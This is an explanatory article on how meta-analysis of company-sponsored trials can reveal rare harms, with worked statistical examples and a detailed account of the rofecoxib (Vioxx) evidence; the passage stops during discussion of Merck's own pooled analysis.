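# Pooling company-run trials to find harms that single trials missed: rofecoxib, rosiglitazone and the prospects for AI evaluations

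## Why many trials together can show a harm that each alone misses

In a clinical trial of a drug, investigators randomly assign participants to groups called arms. One arm gets the drug and the other gets a comparator, which is either a placebo or another drug. The drug's maker usually pays for the trial and, as its sponsor, usually holds the data. Most such trials are large enough to show whether the drug works but far too small to show whether it causes, for example, one extra heart attack in every 200 patients. A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of several trials, can sometimes show such a harm. Researchers argued in the 2000s that meta-analysis had done so for the painkiller rofecoxib and the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. AI developers also run many of the safety evaluations of their own models, which raises the question of whether pooling could help there too.

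The statistics behind these cases are fairly simple, and one made-up example carries most of them.

### Who runs drug trials, and what they can find

Companies sponsored a little over 80% of the cancer trials listed in the US registry from 2008 to 2024, according to Kartal Allen (2026) in *Industry and federally backed cancer trials diverge in goals, analysis finds*. The share varies by field, but companies play a large part in influential research in all of them. *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*, from the science news service Scimex, reports that of 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018, 68% had industry funding and 47% involved industry analysts.

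A sponsor that wants approval for a drug has to prove a benefit, so it picks a main measure of benefit and enrols enough people to detect a change in it. If a painkiller brings relief to 60% of patients and a placebo to 40%, a trial needs about 95 people per arm for an 80% chance of showing the difference. Sponsors don't do this calculation for harms. Qureshi, Mayo-Wilson and Li (2021) point out in *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable* that investigators rarely choose a harm as a trial's main outcome, and that the trials supporting approval are often too short and too small to detect any but the most common harms.

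Regulators acknowledge this in their rules. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline agreed with American and Japanese regulators, covers drugs that people will take for months or years for conditions that do not threaten life. It sets the usual number of people treated before approval at about 1,500, of whom 300 to 600 should take the drug for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious adverse event (a harmful occurrence recorded during the trial, whether or not the drug caused it), the true yearly rate could still be as high as 3%. The guideline does not require sponsors to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

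Harms can be hard to detect because they are rare, but also because the same illness is common without the drug. If a drug causes an illness that its patients would otherwise almost never get, a handful of cases can raise suspicion. Other drugs make a common illness somewhat more common. When a 65-year-old on a new painkiller has a heart attack, no one can tell from that case whether the painkiller caused it. Only a comparison of heart attack rates between trial arms can show that. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers meta-analysis most useful for these harms, according to its guidance *Meta-Analyses of Randomized Controlled Clinical Trials to Evaluate the Safety* (2018), which is still a draft.

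### One trial of 800 people

Suppose 0.5% of patients on placebo have a heart attack within a year, and a drug doubles this to 1.0%. In a one-year trial with 400 people per arm, we would expect about 2 heart attacks on placebo and 4 on the drug.

There are several ways to express that difference. The relative risk is the share of people with the event in one arm divided by the share in the other, which here is 4/400 over 2/400, or 2.0. The odds ratio uses odds, meaning people with the event divided by people without it, so it is 4/396 over 2/398, or 2.01. The two are nearly the same when events are rare but differ more when events are common. For the painkiller's 60% against 40%, the relative risk of relief is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 2.25. Neither of these relative measures shows how many people are harmed. The risk difference does, and here it is half a percentage point, or one extra heart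 attack for every 200 people treated for a year.

A hazard ratio takes time into account by comparing the rates at which events occur among people still under observation. If everyone in the example stays for the full year, the hazard ratio is also about 2. But suppose half of the drug arm drops out after six months. The 4 heart attacks on the drug then occur over 300 person-years of observation instead of 400, so the ratio of the two rates is about 2.7, although the relative risk is still 2.0. This difference matters in practice because sponsors' trials of drugs with unpleasant side effects often lose more people from one arm than from the other.

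Four heart attacks against two is very weak evidence of harm. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the trial. Here the interval for the ratio between the two arms runs from 0.37 to 10.9, so the data are compatible with a drug that prevents nearly two-thirds of heart attacks and with one that multiplies them by nearly 11. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug had no effect. Under that assumption, each of the six heart attacks is equally likely to fall in either arm, like a coin toss. Six tosses give a split other than three and three 69% of the time, and every such split is at least as lopsided as four and two, so p = 0.69. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which usually goes with a confidence interval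 that excludes a ratio of 1.

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will reach significance when the effect is real. The trial of 800 people has a power of about 5% by the coin-toss test. The standard formula gives about 4,700 people per arm for 80% power, fifty times as many as were needed to show the painkiller's benefit. If all 1,500 people in a typical approval file took the drug for a full year and another 1,500 took placebo, the power would still be only about 35%.

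In about 27 of every 100 trials of this size, the arm on the harmful drug would, by chance, have no more heart attacks than the placebo arm. A sponsor could run several trials in good faith, find no significant difference in any of them and no excess of heart attacks at all in one or two, and conclude that the drug was safe for the heart.

### Ten trials

If the sponsor runs ten such trials and each comes out as expected, together they have 20 heart attacks on placebo and 40 on the drug. The relative risk is still 2.0, but the confidence interval narrows to between 1.17 and 3.41, and p is about 0.01. The ten trials together give fairly strong evidence of harm, though none gave more than weak evidence alone. Their combined power is still slightly low, at about 74%, and it takes twelve trials to pass 80%.

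It would be tempting to add up the columns, all the drug patients on one side and all the comparator patients on the other. That can go badly wrong when trials put different shares of their participants on the drug. The FDA gives an invented example in which two drugs carry the same risk in every trial:

| Trial | Drug A: events / patients | Drug B: events / patients | Risk in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
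| 1 | 1 / 100 | 2 / 200 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1 / 100 | 2 / 200 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 200 / 1,200 | 50 / 300 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 2 / 200 | 2 / 200 | 1.0% |
| Sum | 204 / 1,600 (12.8%) | 56 / 900 (6.2%) | |

Trial 3 enrolled people at much higher risk and gave most of them drug A. When the patients from all the trials are added together, three-quarters of those on drug A come from Trial 3, compared with only a third of those on drug B, so drug A looks twice as dangerous. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Analysts can avoid it by comparing each drug arm only with the comparator arm of its own trial, which keeps the benefit of randomization, and then averaging the results.

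That average is a weighted one. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviewers of medical evidence, give the general form:

pooled effect = sum of (effect in each trial × its weight) ÷ sum of the weights

To pool ratios, analysts average their logarithms and convert the result back to a ratio. In the most common method, each trial's weight is 1 divided by the variance of its estimate, so more precise trials count for more. A trial with 2 events in one arm and 4 in the other has a weight of about 1.3, and one with 20 and 40 has a weight of about 13. The weight depends far more on the number of events than on the number of participants. A trial of 4,000 healthy young people per arm, with 2 heart attacks in one arm and 4 in the other, also has a weight of about 1.3, no more than the first trial, which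 is a tenth of its size.

The same method breaks down when events are very few, because its variance formula assumes large numbers and divides by the event counts, some of which may be zero. An alternative, named after the British statistician Richard Peto, compares the number of events in the drug arm with the number expected if the drug does nothing. In a trial with equal arms and six heart attacks, the expected number is three. Four occurred, an excess of 1. The analyst adds up these excesses over all the trials, then divides by the sum of the variances they would have by chance alone (about 1.5 per trial here). The result is the logarithm of the odds ratio. For the ten trials, that is 10 divided by 14.9, or 0.67, which converts to an odds ratio of 1.96, with a confidence interval from 1.18 to 3.25.

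Deeks and colleagues report that in simulations, Peto's method was the least biased and most powerful when fewer than 1% of participants had the event, provided the arms were of similar size and the effect was not very large. A sponsor that tests three doses of its drug against a single placebo group has unequal arms, so the method can give misleading results.

In Peto's method, a zero-event trial, one in which nobody in any arm had the event, contributes no excess and no variance, so it drops out. Some analysts dislike this because leaving out thousands of people who took the drug without a heart attack seems to them to discard good news. One way to keep such trials is to add half an event to each empty cell, but Deeks and colleagues warn that this usually pulls estimates towards no difference, and the FDA advises against it. Another is to pool risk differences, which can be calculated even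 when neither arm has an event, but in simulations this gave confidence intervals too wide to detect much. Analysts disagree partly because they are asking different questions. A zero-event trial provides evidence about how rare heart attacks are among such patients, but none about whether the drug makes them relatively more frequent.

### When the trials disagree

The examples so far have assumed that every trial has the same true relative risk. A fixed-effect model makes this assumption and attributes all the differences between results to chance. A random-effects model assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial, perhaps because doses, patients or lengths of treatment differ, and it estimates the average of those effects. The analyst adds an estimate of the variance between trials to each trial's own variance before computing the weights. This makes the weights more equal and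 widens the confidence interval. If the between-trial variance is 0.1, the trial with 20 events against 40 counts about five times as much as the trial with 2 against 4, instead of ten times.

Researchers still disagree about which model to use. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, hold that a random-effects model is typically right and a fixed-effect model rarely so, because real trials are hardly ever copies of each other. That description of trials is hard to fault, but the advice for finding rare harms tends the other way. The FDA notes that a fixed-effect model usually has the most power to detect a risk, and suggests that a random-effects model may be better for estimating the size of the risk once there is reason to believe it exists. Deeks and colleagues go further and would avoid the common random-effects method altogether when events are rare; in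 their view, the first task is to find out whether the data contain any signal. Hodkinson and Kontopantelis compared nine methods across 360 simulated scenarios and also found that standard methods often distort the results when data are sparse.

The FDA and Deeks seem to have the stronger argument here. The random-effects model depends on an estimate of how much the true effect varies between trials, which the data barely determine when an arm has only two to four events. That estimate can easily be zero, in which case the two models give identical answers, so a report that "both models agree" is less reassuring than it sounds.

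The same weakness affects I-squared, the usual measure of heterogeneity, which is variation between study results beyond what chance would produce. I-squared is the percentage of the observed variation between estimates that is due to real differences rather than chance. To calculate it, analysts square each trial's distance from the pooled result, multiply that by the trial's weight, and add up these values to get Q. If the trials' results differed only by chance, Q should be about the number of trials minus one. I-squared is then the excess over that number as a percentage of Q, or zero if there is no excess.

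Two hypothetical trials, each with 400 people per arm, could have opposite results. One has 4 heart attacks on the drug and 2 on placebo, and the other has 2 and 4. The relative risks are 2.0 and 0.5, but I-squared is 22%, which is in the range that Deeks and colleagues' rough guide labels as possibly unimportant. With ten times as many people and events, the relative risks would be the same, but I-squared would be 92%. A low I-squared is therefore close to worthless as evidence that trials agree when there are few events. A high I-squared is also limited because, as Brini and Leung stress, it is a proportion. An I-squared of 90% can describe trials that all found a harm, but of different sizes, as well as trials that found opposite effects.

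### Event counts and patient records

Pooling in this way needs only four numbers from each trial: the participants and the events in each arm. These summary data appear in journal articles, regulators' reviews and public registries, so anyone can use them without asking the sponsor. But trial reports usually list only some of the harms that investigators recorded, and the rules for choosing them differ between documents even for the same trial, according to Qureshi and colleagues. Often a report includes only harms above a certain frequency, which excludes the rare events that pooling could help detect. Sometimes trialists omit a harm deliberately. Qureshi and colleagues cite a trialist who told interviewers that the team had dropped an analysis showing more harm on the active treatment, because nobody had expected the result and they worried about how it would affect people's understanding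 of the study.

Similar problems persist in current research on GLP-1 drugs, which are used to treat diabetes and obesity. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* (2026) describes meta-analyses that used similar criteria but reached different conclusions, and others whose event counts did not match the original publications.

Individual participant data are each person's trial records, including the dates of events. With them, an analyst can compute hazard ratios, see who left the trial and when, and separate heart attacks during treatment from those after it stopped. They also allow retrospective adjudication, in which a committee that does not know which arm a patient was in reviews the recorded events and decides which meet a set definition of, for instance, a heart attack. The FDA observes that published articles often leave out whether an event happened on or off the drug,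 and whether all the trials defined it in the same way. But it accepts that summary data are sometimes enough to identify a risk or rule one out.

The obstacle is access, because the sponsor holds the records and outsiders depend on its consent, on a regulator, or on sharing platforms such as Vivli and Yale University's YODA project. Even with access, combining files from different trials takes a lot of work. Outside researchers who suspect a harm therefore tend to start with the public counts, and a sponsor that disputes the result can reply that its records show something else.

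### Repeating the analysis as trials arrive

An ordinary meta-analysis pools a finished set of trials once. A cumulative meta-analysis repeats the calculation as each trial is added in date order, to show when the evidence first became convincing. Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992) named the method and made it well known with *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, which applied it to 15 treatments and preventive measures for heart attack.

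Their best-known example is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Investigators ran 33 trials of it as an intravenous treatment between 1959 and 1988. Lau and colleagues found that the combined results already showed a significant reduction in deaths by 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, at an odds ratio of 0.74 (confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92). The next 25 trials enrolled another 34,542 patients and mainly narrowed the interval. Two of them, GISSI in Italy and the international ISIS-2, accounted for nearly 29,000 of those patients. This implies that doctors kept assigning patients to placebo or no treatment for years after pooling the existing trials could have shown that streptokinase reduced deaths.

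The example was about a benefit, but the same reasoning applies equally to harms, as Lau and colleagues noted. However, each new calculation is another chance for a result to look statistically significant by luck. The probability of at least one such false result rises from 5% with a single analysis to about 19% with ten evenly spaced analyses as the data accumulate. One remedy, borrowed from the monitoring of single large trials, is to require a much more extreme result when there are few data and relax that threshold as more arrive.

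*Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction* (Boesen and Gluud, 2024) applied this stricter test to the streptokinase trials. The evidence for fewer deaths crossed their boundary in 1985, when the ISAM trial was completed, twelve years after the date Lau and colleagues had given. By then, investigators had launched the GISSI and ISIS-2 trials without having seen ISAM's published results. The exact date depends on assumptions. Boesen and Gluud estimated that a firm conclusion needed 8,597 patients, but other plausible inputs gave anything from 5,502 to 32,668, and they had not registered their analysis plan in advance.

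Their other objection, that the early trials should never have been pooled, is probably more serious. Some compared streptokinase with placebo and others with heparin, another drug against clotting. Some counted deaths at three weeks and others at six months. Several were not blinded, so doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. On this view the two giant trials were justified, because before ISAM there had been no large, blinded, placebo-controlled trial.

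If analysts wait too long to declare that a treatment works, patients go without it, but if they wait too long to declare that a drug on the market causes heart attacks, patients go on taking it. A boundary strict enough to prevent nearly all false alarms will also delay true ones. The FDA asks analysts who update a safety meta-analysis to account for repeated testing, but it doesn't set a particular boundary.

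## Rofecoxib: the signal in public files, 2000 to 2004

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller for arthritis and other conditions. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block both COX-2, an enzyme that drives pain and inflammation, and COX-1, a related enzyme that helps protect the stomach lining. As a result, people who take them for long periods often get ulcers. Rofecoxib blocked COX-2 and largely spared COX-1. The FDA approved it in 1999, and its sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003 (Carné and Cruz, 2005, *Ten lessons to be learned from the withdrawal of Vioxx (rofecoxib)*). An estimated 80 million people took it (Walling, 2005, *Degree of Cardiovascular Risk from Use of Rofecoxib*).

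Merck withdrew rofecoxib on September 30, 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Five weeks later, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) argued in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* that results available to the FDA had shown the danger by the end of 2000.

### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

Most of the argument is about one trial, VIGOR, which Merck ran to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reports that investigators randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to 50 mg of rofecoxib a day or to naproxen twice a day, and followed them for a median of nine months. The trial met its aim, with 2.1 ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 4.5 on naproxen. But 0.4% of the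 rofecoxib arm had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen arm.

VIGOR had no placebo arm, so it could not show whether that difference arose because naproxen prevented heart attacks, rofecoxib caused them, or both. Naproxen also blocks COX-1 in platelets, the blood cells that start clots, so it might prevent heart attacks much as low-dose aspirin does. Blood vessel walls use COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which widens vessels and discourages clotting. Rofecoxib suppressed prostacyclin without restraining the platelets, so it might cause heart attacks.

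Bombardier and colleagues reported the result as a lower rate on naproxen, with a relative risk of 0.2. Before the results came in, the trial's planners had already foreseen that older painkillers might prevent some clots, and independent committees adjudicated heart attacks and strokes for use in a future meta-analysis.

Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, at first suspected that rofecoxib itself had caused the cardiovascular events. In an email sent the day the results reached the company, he wrote that the events "are clearly there" and called the problem "mechanism-based". According to California Healthline's *Merck Officials Explain Internal Documents Related To Safety Risks of Vioxx*, Merck said that the email recorded a first impression, and that the company had then unblinded two placebo-controlled trials in Alzheimer's patients and found no added risk.

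Regulators in Australia and elsewhere accepted the naproxen explanation, according to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom, 2004), but not everyone did. Mukherjee (2001) reviewed the FDA submissions as well as the journals and highlighted a relative risk of 2.38 (confidence interval 1.39 to 4.00) in VIGOR for heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events combined. In 2002 the FDA had the label changed to mention the cardiovascular findings.

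The journal article also left out three heart attacks, all in patients taking rofecoxib. Including them raises the count on rofecoxib from 17 to 20, against 4 in the comparison group, and the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13). The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, wrote in *Expression of Concern* (2005) that at least two of the article's authors had known about the three cases four and a half months before publication. The trial's authors replied in 2006 that the cases occurred after a cut-off date set in advance. The FDA had made the fuller count public in 2001.

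### APPROVe and the withdrawal

APPROVe, the trial that ended rofecoxib's sale, compared the drug with placebo, so the naproxen explanation could not apply to it. Merck was testing whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel from returning. Investigators assigned 1,287 people to 25 mg a day, half the VIGOR dose, and 1,299 to placebo, for three years. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, counted 46 people with confirmed clotting events on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, or 1.50 against 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11, p = 0.008). Heart attacks accounted for 21 of the events on rofecoxib and 9 on placebo.

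Merck stressed that the two arms had similar rates for the first 18 months. If the drug became dangerous only after 18 months, the shorter arthritis trials could not have revealed the danger, and nobody could have been expected to see it sooner. But Bresalier and colleagues chose the 18-month split after seeing the data. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the trial's final analysis, included at least a year of follow-up after treatment for most participants. It covered a narrower set of events (heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular or unknown causes). There were 59 on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.79 (1.17 to 2.73). The ratio did not change much over time, and the data were compatible with a risk that began early.

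### The cumulative meta-analysis

Jüni and colleagues asked when the evidence of cardiovascular harm would have become convincing if someone had pooled the trial results as they came out. They looked for randomized trials comparing rofecoxib with placebo or another anti-inflammatory painkiller in adults with chronic muscle, bone or joint conditions. Of 32 eligible trials, 14 had no cardiovascular data available to outsiders. The remaining 18, all sponsored by Merck, had 25,273 patients and ran from four weeks to just over a year.

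Where a published article and the FDA's files gave different event counts, the team used the FDA's, so it counted VIGOR as 20 heart attacks against 4. It included each result from the year it first became available, through submission to the FDA, presentation at a major conference or publication. Submissions to the FDA are not immediately public, so the series shows what the agency and the company could have known each year, and outsiders would sometimes have seen the same figures later.

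There were 64 heart attacks in the pool, 52 on rofecoxib and 12 on the comparators. The raw ratio exaggerates the difference because many trials had two or three rofecoxib arms and one control arm. Comparing arms within each trial gave a relative risk of 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02). The evidence built up like this:

| Results added | Total patients | Total heart attacks | p-value of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
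| First nine comparisons | 5,193 | 16 | 0.855 |
| VIGOR (naproxen) | 13,269 | 40 | 0.070 |
| A trial against nabumetone and placebo | 14,247 | 44 | 0.034 |
| A trial against naproxen and placebo | 15,156 | 46 | 0.025 |
| ADVANTAGE (naproxen) | 20,742 | 52 | 0.010 |
| Three more comparisons, to October 2001 | 21,432 | 64 | 0.007 |

The first nine comparisons showed no sign of harm. VIGOR then added 24 heart attacks, more than those nine combined, and three further trials brought the relative risk to 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33) by the end of 2000. The series stops after October 2001 because later trials did not report cardiovascular outcomes. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

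They also estimated how many people the drug might have harmed. The trials had mostly excluded people with heart disease, and the median heart attack rate in their control arms was 1.45 per 1,000 patient-years. Among people on Tennessee's public health insurance, the rate was 11.6, and over 40% of the rofecoxib users there had a history of cardiovascular disease. If the relative risk of 2.24 held for both groups, the drug would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 people like those in the trials, and one for every 70 users on Tennessee's public insurance.

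### What pooling added to VIGOR

VIGOR's result was statistically significant on its own. If the two drugs carried equal risk, the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 4 would be about 0.0015. Pooling VIGOR with the nine earlier comparisons gave a p-value of 0.070, so pooling at first made the evidence look weaker.

The published confidence intervals imply that VIGOR had about 30% of the weight in the final pool. Without it, the relative risk is about 1.6, with an interval from roughly 0.8 to 3.2. This is a fairer test of whether the other trials confirmed the risk, since VIGOR was the reason people were looking at heart attacks. The other trials leaned towards harm but did not establish it. Carné and Cruz similarly wrote that VIGOR was still the largest piece of evidence and that the data did not rule out a protective effect of naproxen.

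What pooling could have added was a comparison with something other than naproxen. Here are the results by comparator, which Walling also reprints:

| Comparator | Relative risk of heart attack | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1.04 | 0.34 to 3.12 |
| Painkillers other than naproxen | 1.55 | 0.55 to 4.36 |
| Naproxen | 2.93 | 1.36 to 6.33 |

One would expect this pattern if naproxen protected the heart and rofecoxib had no effect on it, but chance could also easily produce it. Jüni and colleagues tested whether the relative risk differed by comparator, got p = 0.41, and pooled the three groups.

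Senn (2009), in *Overstating the evidence*, thought it was a mistake to pool the naproxen and placebo comparisons because a test found no significant difference between them. A significant result from a pool with mixed comparators shows that rofecoxib differs from at least one of them, but not necessarily from placebo. The non-significant test doesn't settle the matter, because with so few events in the placebo comparisons it would have missed all but an enormous difference. If the naproxen and placebo groups are treated as independent, the relative risk against naproxen could be anything from about a quarter lower than the one against placebo to 11 times as high. Senn added that the procedure is easy to abuse. Someone with plenty of data showing that drug A beats drug C could run a tiny trial of A against B, find no significant difference, pool A with B for that reason, and use the combined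 data to "prove" that B beats C.

Jüni and colleagues also argued that naproxen could not prevent enough heart attacks to explain the VIGOR result. They pooled 11 observational studies and found a relative risk of heart attack of 0.86 (0.75 to 0.99) for people taking naproxen, a reduction of about 25% at most. If rofecoxib had been harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks in VIGOR, or 40% at the bottom of the trial's confidence interval.

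The results of these studies varied considerably (I-squared was 68%), and the studies that Merck funded found more protection than the rest. Four drew on the same British database, so they may have counted some of the same patients. Andreas Moan of Merck's Norwegian subsidiary argued in *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* ("Could Vioxx have been withdrawn earlier?", 2005) that naproxen suppresses platelets almost completely when people take it strictly twice a day. Patients in everyday care often miss doses, so observational studies might understate naproxen's effect in VIGOR. The understatement would have to be very large to account for a fivefold difference.

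Senn pointed to a formal way of using such data, the putative placebo method, which multiplies the relative risk of rofecoxib against naproxen by that of naproxen against no treatment. Jüni and colleagues' figures give 2.93 × 0.86, or about 2.5, with an interval from about 1.2 to 5.5. Averaging this indirect estimate with the direct estimate of 1.04, weighting each by its precision, gives about 1.9, with an interval that just reaches 1. So by 2001 there was strong evidence that rofecoxib was worse than naproxen, but the evidence that it was worse than placebo was only suggestive and relied on observational studies.

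For a patient choosing between two painkillers, the comparison with naproxen was arguably the one that mattered. Senn, who declared consulting work for drug companies, did not think uncertainty about how rofecoxib compared with placebo excused Merck. Senn thought that from 2000 on, doctors should have told patients they were trading one risk for another, whatever the cause. In VIGOR, for every 1,000 people treated for a year, rofecoxib prevented about 8 of the most serious gut complications and was associated with about 6 more heart attacks, compared with naproxen.

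The difference between trials with and without an external adjudication committee probably means less than it seems to. The relative risk was 3.88 (1.88 to 8.02) in trials with a committee and 0.79 (0.29 to 2.13) in the others (p = 0.011 for the difference). Jüni and colleagues suspected that sloppy classification of events had hidden the harm in trials without a committee. That may be right, but Merck introduced its adjudication procedure in 1998, so the trials with committees tended to be the later ones, including VIGOR and ADVANTAGE, which compared rofecoxib with naproxen. The data therefore don't show how much of the difference came from adjudication and how much from the comparator.

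### The trials left out

Merck's researchers objected that the meta-analysis had pooled trials that did not belong together. Senn rejected that complaint, arguing that no principle requires analysts to pool only similar trials. Merck's other objection, that trials were missing, was better. Jüni and colleagues had limited their search to arthritis and similar conditions, so they left out the placebo-controlled trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory loss, which would have supplied the placebo comparisons the pool lacked. Merck's briefing for the FDA's advisers, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), cited those trials, the company's large arthritis studies and its own pooled analysis as showing no discernible difference between rofecoxib and placebo before APPROVe.

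The Swedish drug regulator agreed with Merck. In the assessment Moan quotes, the agency said that the article left out relevant data, that no controlled data before APPROVe had indicated a difference from placebo in the risk of heart attack, and that there had been no basis for withdrawing the drug earlier.

In their article, Jüni and colleagues had acknowledged the gap. The FDA's files contained safety data for most of the arthritis trials but not for the more recent Alzheimer's studies, and only one Alzheimer's trial had published heart attack figures. That trial recorded 3 heart attacks among 122 people on rofecoxib and 1 among 229 on naproxen or placebo, too few to be conclusive. They also gave reasons to distrust Merck's reassuring pooled analyses. The company had counted heart attacks together with other events that the drug might not affect, which would dilute any increase, and had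 included events that no independent committee had reviewed.

Jüni and colleagues' own data give some support to the first of these reasons. For the broader set of events that Merck used, the relative risk was 1.55 (1.05 to 2.29), lower than for heart attacks alone. For strokes it was 1.02 (0.54 to 1.93). But the choice of outcome can favour either side. Jüni and colleagues made heart attacks their main outcome in 2004, when it was already widely known that the difference in VIGOR was in heart attacks.

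The regulator was probably right that the public evidence from placebo comparisons was thin, and the pool was indeed incomplete. But outsiders could not have completed it, because Merck held the missing records. Joseph Ross and colleagues pooled the company's placebo-controlled trials after litigation had opened its files.

The two sides also wanted different amounts of proof. The regulator looked for controlled data showing that rofecoxib was worse than placebo. Jüni and colleagues applied the standard in Merck's withdrawal announcement, which cited the questions raised by the data and the availability of other treatments. In 2000, the data already raised questions and pharmacies already stocked several older painkillers. Moan said that Merck could have kept selling the drug with a revised label even after APPROVe.

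Carné and Cruz called it "unfair" to judge a withdrawal by a cumulative meta-analysis done afterwards, since regulators weigh laboratory work, case reports and observational studies as well as trials. Dating each result by when it became available addresses part of this complaint. Observational data would not necessarily have given regulators a clearer or earlier answer, because two later studies of health records reached conflicting results about when the risk could be detected. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, a 2026 study of UK patient records, found a significant association with major cardiovascular events only in the drug's third year on the market. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (2018) used a different method on records from several European countries and found a strong association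 with heart attacks by the third quarter of 2000.

### Does the result survive repeated looks?

Jüni and colleagues calculated a new p-value after each of 16 comparisons without correcting for the repeated testing. Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14% with five tests and 19% with ten. The chance grows more slowly than it would with separate experiments, where five tests would raise it to 23%, because each new test reuses most of the earlier data.

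Sequential boundaries keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5% by lowering the p-value threshold for each look at the data. The simplest, named after the statistician Stuart Pocock, uses the same threshold every time, about 0.016 for five looks. If the FDA had pooled the trials once a year from 1997 to 2001, the result at the end of 2000 (p = 0.010) would have met that threshold. If it had recalculated after each of the 16 comparisons, the threshold would have been about 0.008, and the result would not have met it until 2001, when p reached 0.007.

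The O'Brien–Fleming boundary, like the one Boesen and Gluud applied to streptokinase, is very strict early on and relaxes as data arrive. To use it, an analyst has to decide how much total evidence would be enough. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk, the trials' weights have to add up to about 16. At the end of 2000 they added up to about 9.6, or 59% of the required total, and the result narrowly missed the significance threshold of roughly 0.007. A year later they had reached 68%, the threshold was about 0.01, and the result met it. For a 90% chance of detecting a doubled risk, the weights would have had to add up to about 22, and the result would not have crossed the boundary in either year.

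APPROVe's result was not adjusted for repeated looks at the data either. Its safety board reviewed the data periodically, and Bresalier and colleagues report that the trial had no formal stopping rule.

A practical drawback of using either kind of boundary to pool trials is that both need a plan. A trial's investigators can fix the number of looks or the final sample size in advance, but nobody decides at the outset how many trials a sponsor will run, and sponsors often start new trials because of what earlier ones found. Anytime-valid methods need no such plan. Judith ter Schure and Peter Grünwald developed one for meta-analysis, ALL-IN, that lets analysts update a pool whenever data arrive, even in the middle of a trial, and stop whenever they like.

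The analyst keeps a running score, starting at 1, of how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Suppose the analyst decides in advance to compare "rofecoxib doubles the risk" with "there is no difference". In a trial with equal arms, two-thirds of heart attacks should fall in the rofecoxib arm if the risk is doubled, and half if there is no difference. Each heart attack on rofecoxib therefore multiplies the score by 4/3, and each one on the comparator multiplies it by 2/3. If there is no difference, the probability that the score will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the analyst can treat a score of 20 as equivalent to p = 0.05 without planning how many times to check the data.

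For VIGOR the score is (4/3)^20 × (2/3)^4, or about 62, well above the threshold of 20. Adding all the other trials up to the end of 2001 would roughly double it. The score depends on the starting hypothesis, though, and an analyst who had assumed a 50% increase instead of a doubling would have had a score of about 16 from VIGOR, just below the threshold. Correcting for repeated looks also doesn't correct for the choice of outcome. Heart attacks were one of many kinds of adverse event that VIGOR's investigators recorded, and with enough kinds, some will differ between arms by chance.

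Even so, repeated looks seem a minor weakness in the case against rofecoxib. VIGOR's result did not come from repeatedly testing the same data, and it is strong enough to hold up under most reasonable corrections. The comparator is a bigger problem, and no boundary corrects for it. VIGOR and the three trials after it added 36 heart attacks to the pool, 32 of them from trials with a naproxen arm.

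## Rofecoxib: the same question asked of the company's own data

Merck held the individual participant data from its whole programme, so it did not have to rely on public event counts. When it pooled the data in 2000, it found no sign that rofecoxib was worse for the heart than placebo. Litigation later gave outside researchers access to many of the same records, and they pooled them and found an increased risk. Even with individual records, analysts must decide which trials to pool, which events to count and when to stop counting, and here those decisions greatly changed the result.

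### Merck's pool

Konstam, Weir and colleagues (2001), in *Cardiovascular thrombotic events in controlled, clinical trials of rofecoxib*, analysed 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients. Five of the authors worked for Merck. Their outcome was a composite, meaning that it counted several kinds of event as one: heart attacks, strokes, and deaths from cardiovascular causes, bleeding or unknown causes. They kept the three kinds of comparator apart:

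| Comparator | Patient-years | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 3,867 | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.38 |
| Painkillers other than naproxen | 2,918 | 0.79 | 0.40 to 1.55 |
| Naproxen | 8,364 | 1.69 | 1.07 to 2.69 |

They concluded that there was no evidence of excess risk against placebo, and that naproxen's effect on platelets probably explained the rest.

This pool included the placebo comparisons that Jüni and colleagues lacked. Two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory loss supplied about 61% of the patient-years in the placebo row. According to Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*, by September 2000 doctors in those trials had reported serious clotting events in 32 of 1,041 people on rofecoxib and 40 of 1,050 on placebo, a relative risk of 0.85 (0.53 to 1.35).

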